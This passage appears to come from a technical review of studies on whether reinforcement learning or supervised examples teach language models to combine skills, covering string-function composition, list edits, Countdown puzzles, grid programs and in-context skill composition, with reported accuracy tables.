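The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17 per cent of three-number puzzles. Further reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to 20 per cent, and training that included combinations of string functions raised it to 35 per cent. A model trained on the string combinations but not on the basics of Countdown failed completely.

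On five-function problems, the lead of a model trained with reinforcement learning over the original model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with a thousand. Critics of reinforcement learning argue that it only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, which would mean the original model should catch up when it gets many attempts. It did catch up on two-function problems.

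*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) extends the string task with problems such as f₇(f₁₁(x), f₃(x)), in which one function takes the results of two others as input. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training again improved accuracy on combinations of several depths. The paper attributes the improvement to reusable modules, but accuracy alone can't identify them.

### Practising the parts separately

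In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) found much less transfer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,000 mathematics problems that exercised two skills separately, then tested it on problems that needed both. Training often greatly improved the separate skills. For example, accuracy on one geometry task rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13 per cent. Accuracy on the combined problems mostly rose by a few points or not at all, though it rose by 7.5 and 15 points for two closely related pairs of skills.

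This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that practice on single functions isn't enough. But OMEGA also asks for a harder kind of combination. In one example, the training problems ask for the greatest common divisor of two integers and for the real roots of a polynomial. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4.

These polynomials factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. That factor has no real roots, so a model that compared the real roots of both polynomials would miss it. Sun and colleagues deliberately avoided problems that a model could solve by applying one skill and then the other. We can therefore learn little from OMEGA's results about whether a model can compute g(f(x)) when explicitly prompted to do so.

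For plain sequences of operations, there is a more direct comparison in He, Li and colleagues (2026), *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. A single-step problem might ask a model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0. A combined problem continues like this:

1. Insert 4 at position 2, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3].
2. Delete position 0, which gives [2, 4, 3].
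3. Insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

Reinforcement learning on single steps barely helped Qwen3-4B solve problems that combined those steps. Training on the combined problems improved accuracy on them and generally kept or improved accuracy on single steps. Llama and OLMo models showed the same asymmetry when a sequence mixed insertions and deletions.

He and colleagues give two reasons. First, small errors add up. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete all 30 steps of a sequence correctly about 21 per cent of the time. Second, a sequence produces intermediate lists that may never appear in single-step training, which resembles the gaps in module coverage that hurt Pruthi and colleagues' models.

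The hardest problems required the model to compute several results separately and combine them later. A model trained only on single steps did those almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger combined problems. Even the model trained on combined problems got much worse as they grew. Each time it combined results, it had to find earlier ones in its own text, whereas a simple chain of steps requires only the latest result.

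### Whether a model needs a first example

Everyone so far agrees that training should include combinations, but they still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can introduce them or whether a model must first see solved examples.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report that their model did need solved examples. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic in which counting restarts at 0 after 10, with a new code for the numbers in every problem. They first trained it on 2,048 solved problems. Some gave a starting number and a sequence of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. They then used reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts, where each part after the first needed the answer to the previous one.

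Reinforcement learning improved accuracy substantially on the longer chains if the solved problems included some with two parts, but not at all if they included none, even though the model could solve the parts individually. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

Another of their experiments shows what reinforcement learning could do with skills the model already had. Some models learned only to work forwards from the start, some only backwards from the result, and others learned both methods. This table gives their accuracy on problems with six to nine steps:

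| Methods in the solved examples | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model that had learned both methods picked between them more or less at random. Reinforcement learning quickly taught it to pick the right one for each problem. None of the models learned the method missing from its examples.

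*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different task. A model is given pairs of coloured grids and must write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, choosing from 119 basic operations. When the model had been trained only on one-operation programs, reinforcement learning left its accuracy on two-operation tasks at 0 per cent, even when a task counted as solved if any of 64 attempts worked.

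Supervised examples did teach the skill, but only if they really needed two steps. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is a single operation. This is the composition equivalence that misled earlier behavioural tests, but here it spoils the training data instead of the test. Even a program that needs two steps can come with grids that a simpler program would also explain. Ma and Anand varied both factors. These are the shares of two-operation tasks that an eight-billion-weight model solved within 64 attempts:

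| Programs in the training examples | Grids chosen to rule out simpler programs | Ordinary grids |
|---|---|---|
| Need two operations | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Can be replaced by one operation | 0.6% | 0.1% |

With 250 good examples, the share rose to 33.6 per cent. Adding reinforcement learning to a model that had such examples raised its score by only 2.1 points with 64 attempts, and didn't raise it with 256 or more. It didn't help with programs of three or four operations either.

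### What might explain the disagreement

How often the model succeeds at the start is probably important. If every attempt at a problem fails, each reward equals the average and GRPO has no successful attempt to learn from. With success rate p and G attempts, the chance of getting both a right and a wrong answer is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

Yuan and colleagues used 16 attempts per problem and began with two-function problems. If a fifth of attempts succeeded, 97 per cent of problems would provide a training signal. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used eight attempts per problem and began with problems that had at least three parts. If 1 per cent of attempts succeeded, only 8 per cent of problems would provide a training signal.

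*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. On sequences of four string functions, reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3 per cent. Supervised practice with combinations brought it to about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50 per cent, with half the training budget. When none of the functions changed the string's length, the last two figures were 48 and 61 per cent. A further test would be to give Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model two-part problems during reinforcement learning, without showing it any solutions.

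The tasks also require different skills. A prompt such as func_2(func_16(x)) specifies both functions and their order, so the model only has to apply them. In the grid tasks, the model must work out which operations to combine, from 119 × 119, or 14,161, ordered pairs. A model could apply specified functions well and still be bad at choosing which ones to use.

Yuan and colleagues' model had not seen their functions combined, but it may have seen other compositions, because Llama's original training included a great deal of code, in which nested calls are common. Reinforcement learning may have taught it to apply a familiar idea to unfamiliar functions. Training a model from scratch avoids this uncertainty. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained one on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew exactly what it had seen. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems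 that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. But the pretraining chains already included examples of one step following another, so the result doesn't show whether the model could have learned to chain steps without such examples.

The starting point may also explain why allowing many attempts erased the benefit of reinforcement learning in Ma and Anand's experiment but increased it in Yuan and colleagues'. Ma and Anand compared reinforcement learning with a model that had already trained on combinations, while Yuan and colleagues' comparison model had trained only on single functions.

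For models that can already chain steps, the practical evidence is more consistent. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing training problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. Training on pairs improved accuracy on chains of three at every model size:

| Model size (weights) | Without joined problems | With joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
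| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

### The shape of the problem

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the arithmetic puzzle Countdown to compare ways of combining skills other than in a chain. They trained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three and four numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the models solved 68 to 75 per cent of five-number puzzles and 41 to 45 per cent of six-number ones.

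Park and colleagues tested new structures separately from longer ones by removing every puzzle of the form A/B + C from training, along with the four-number forms that extend it. The model still learned to solve such puzzles. Before reinforcement learning, it could write expressions of this form but very rarely did so for the right puzzle, even with 512 times as many attempts. These results are good evidence that the model reused smaller parts in a combination it had not practised, although the operations were ordinary arithmetic, which it knew well.

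Some shapes were much harder than others. The table shows how often the models' four-number expressions were correct when the last operation to be computed was a division:

| Shape | Example | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers, then one | (A + B × C) / D | 77% | 83% |
| Two numbers on each side | (A + B) / (C − D) | 88% | 91% |
| One number, then three | A / (B − C/D) | 61% | 80% |

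In the third shape, the model must write "A /" before it has written the expression it will divide by. Park and colleagues call this a lookahead bottleneck. With subtraction in place of division, the small model showed the same pattern, but the seven-billion-weight model did slightly better on the third shape than on the first. Larger models therefore seem to have less of this problem.

Park and colleagues also corrected a bias in how these puzzles are usually made. A random generator can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways, because the order and grouping of the numbers don't matter, but A / (B − C/D) in only one. An average over ordinary puzzles mostly measures the easy shapes, so two studies of Countdown can disagree just because their puzzles have different mixes of shapes.

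### Combining skills from examples in the prompt

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether 12 open-weight models can combine skills shown in the prompt, without further training. In its invented notation, an asterisk before two words means "replace each with its opposite", and a hash sign after them means "swap them". Each prompt contains examples of each symbol alone, a few examples with both, and a question such as `* Rich Humble #`, whose answer is `Proud Poor`.

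More examples of the combination helped, but more examples of the single skills usually made the models worse. Going from 2 to 30 examples of each skill lowered the accuracy of one Llama model with 13 billion weights by 7.5 per cent on average. The models often applied only one of the two operations, and they were more likely to apply an operation alone when they had more examples of it.

Showing the intermediate result in the combined examples didn't reliably help. Given `* Grow Respect #`, a model correctly wrote *Shrink Disrespect*, but then produced *Respect Grow*, swapping the words and also replacing them with their opposites again.

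As a remedy, the researchers labelled each example with the steps it illustrates. An example of opposites becomes "Step 1: Dry Lie, Step 2: Wet Stand, Step 3: ???", and an example of swapping has the question marks in step 1. Given 30 examples of each skill and two of the combination, 11 of the 12 models were more accurate with labelled examples than with plain ones. Mixtral 8x7B's accuracy, for instance, rose from 71.2 to 87.5 per cent.

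Their theory suggests why the labels matter. Suppose each of T steps uses one of H possible functions. A learner that treats the combination as a single unknown function needs a number of examples proportional to

T ln H + ln(1/δ)

where δ is the accepted chance of failure. If the learner knows which step each example belongs to, the number needed per step is proportional to

ln H + ln(T/δ).

With ten steps, 1,000 possible functions and δ = 0.05, these come to about 72 and 12. The constants in front differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The researchers didn't test the strongest models of the time, and newer models may recognise such combinations without labels.

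### What each choice costs

If the steps of a task are known and unlikely to change, explicit modules give the most control. As Sun and Guyon note, one can trace a failure to one stage and repair it without touching the others. They also describe methods that split a trained classifier into a yes-or-no module for each class, and these modules can be recombined into a new classifier without retraining. But the builder must supply the wiring and, for programmer-interpreters, a full record of every call. If the wiring is unknown, the builder must either run a search like Deng and colleagues' or risk modules that don't specialise. A looped transformer is a compromise, since its designer decides only that the same layers will run again.

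Supervised training of an ordinary model can require surprisingly few examples that combine operations, but someone must check that shortcuts can't solve them. Ma and Anand did this by comparing each program with tens of thousands of simpler ones. With the number of examples fixed at 100, accuracy was 14.7 per cent when 16 per cent of them allowed shortcuts, and 3.6 per cent when 77 per cent did. Longer combinations also needed their own examples. Adding 250 three-operation programs raised accuracy on three-operation tasks from 1.0 to 9.2 per cent, but on four-operation tasks only from 1.4 to 3.0 per cent.

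Supervised training on worked steps may also generalise less well to larger problems. In a comparison by He and colleagues, it did well on problems of similar size to those in training but much worse on larger ones, while reinforcement learning declined less. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check final answers, but it uses far more computation. In Yuan and colleagues' set-up, 16 attempts of up to 8,192 tokens each could take 131,072 tokens for a single problem. The builder can waste less computation by starting with the shortest combinations that the model sometimes gets right, and by supplying some solved examples if it never gets any right.

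These training results concern only what the models write, so a builder can't rely on them to make parts inside the network replaceable. Explicit modules at least have known boundaries, but joint training can still make one module depend on another's quirks.
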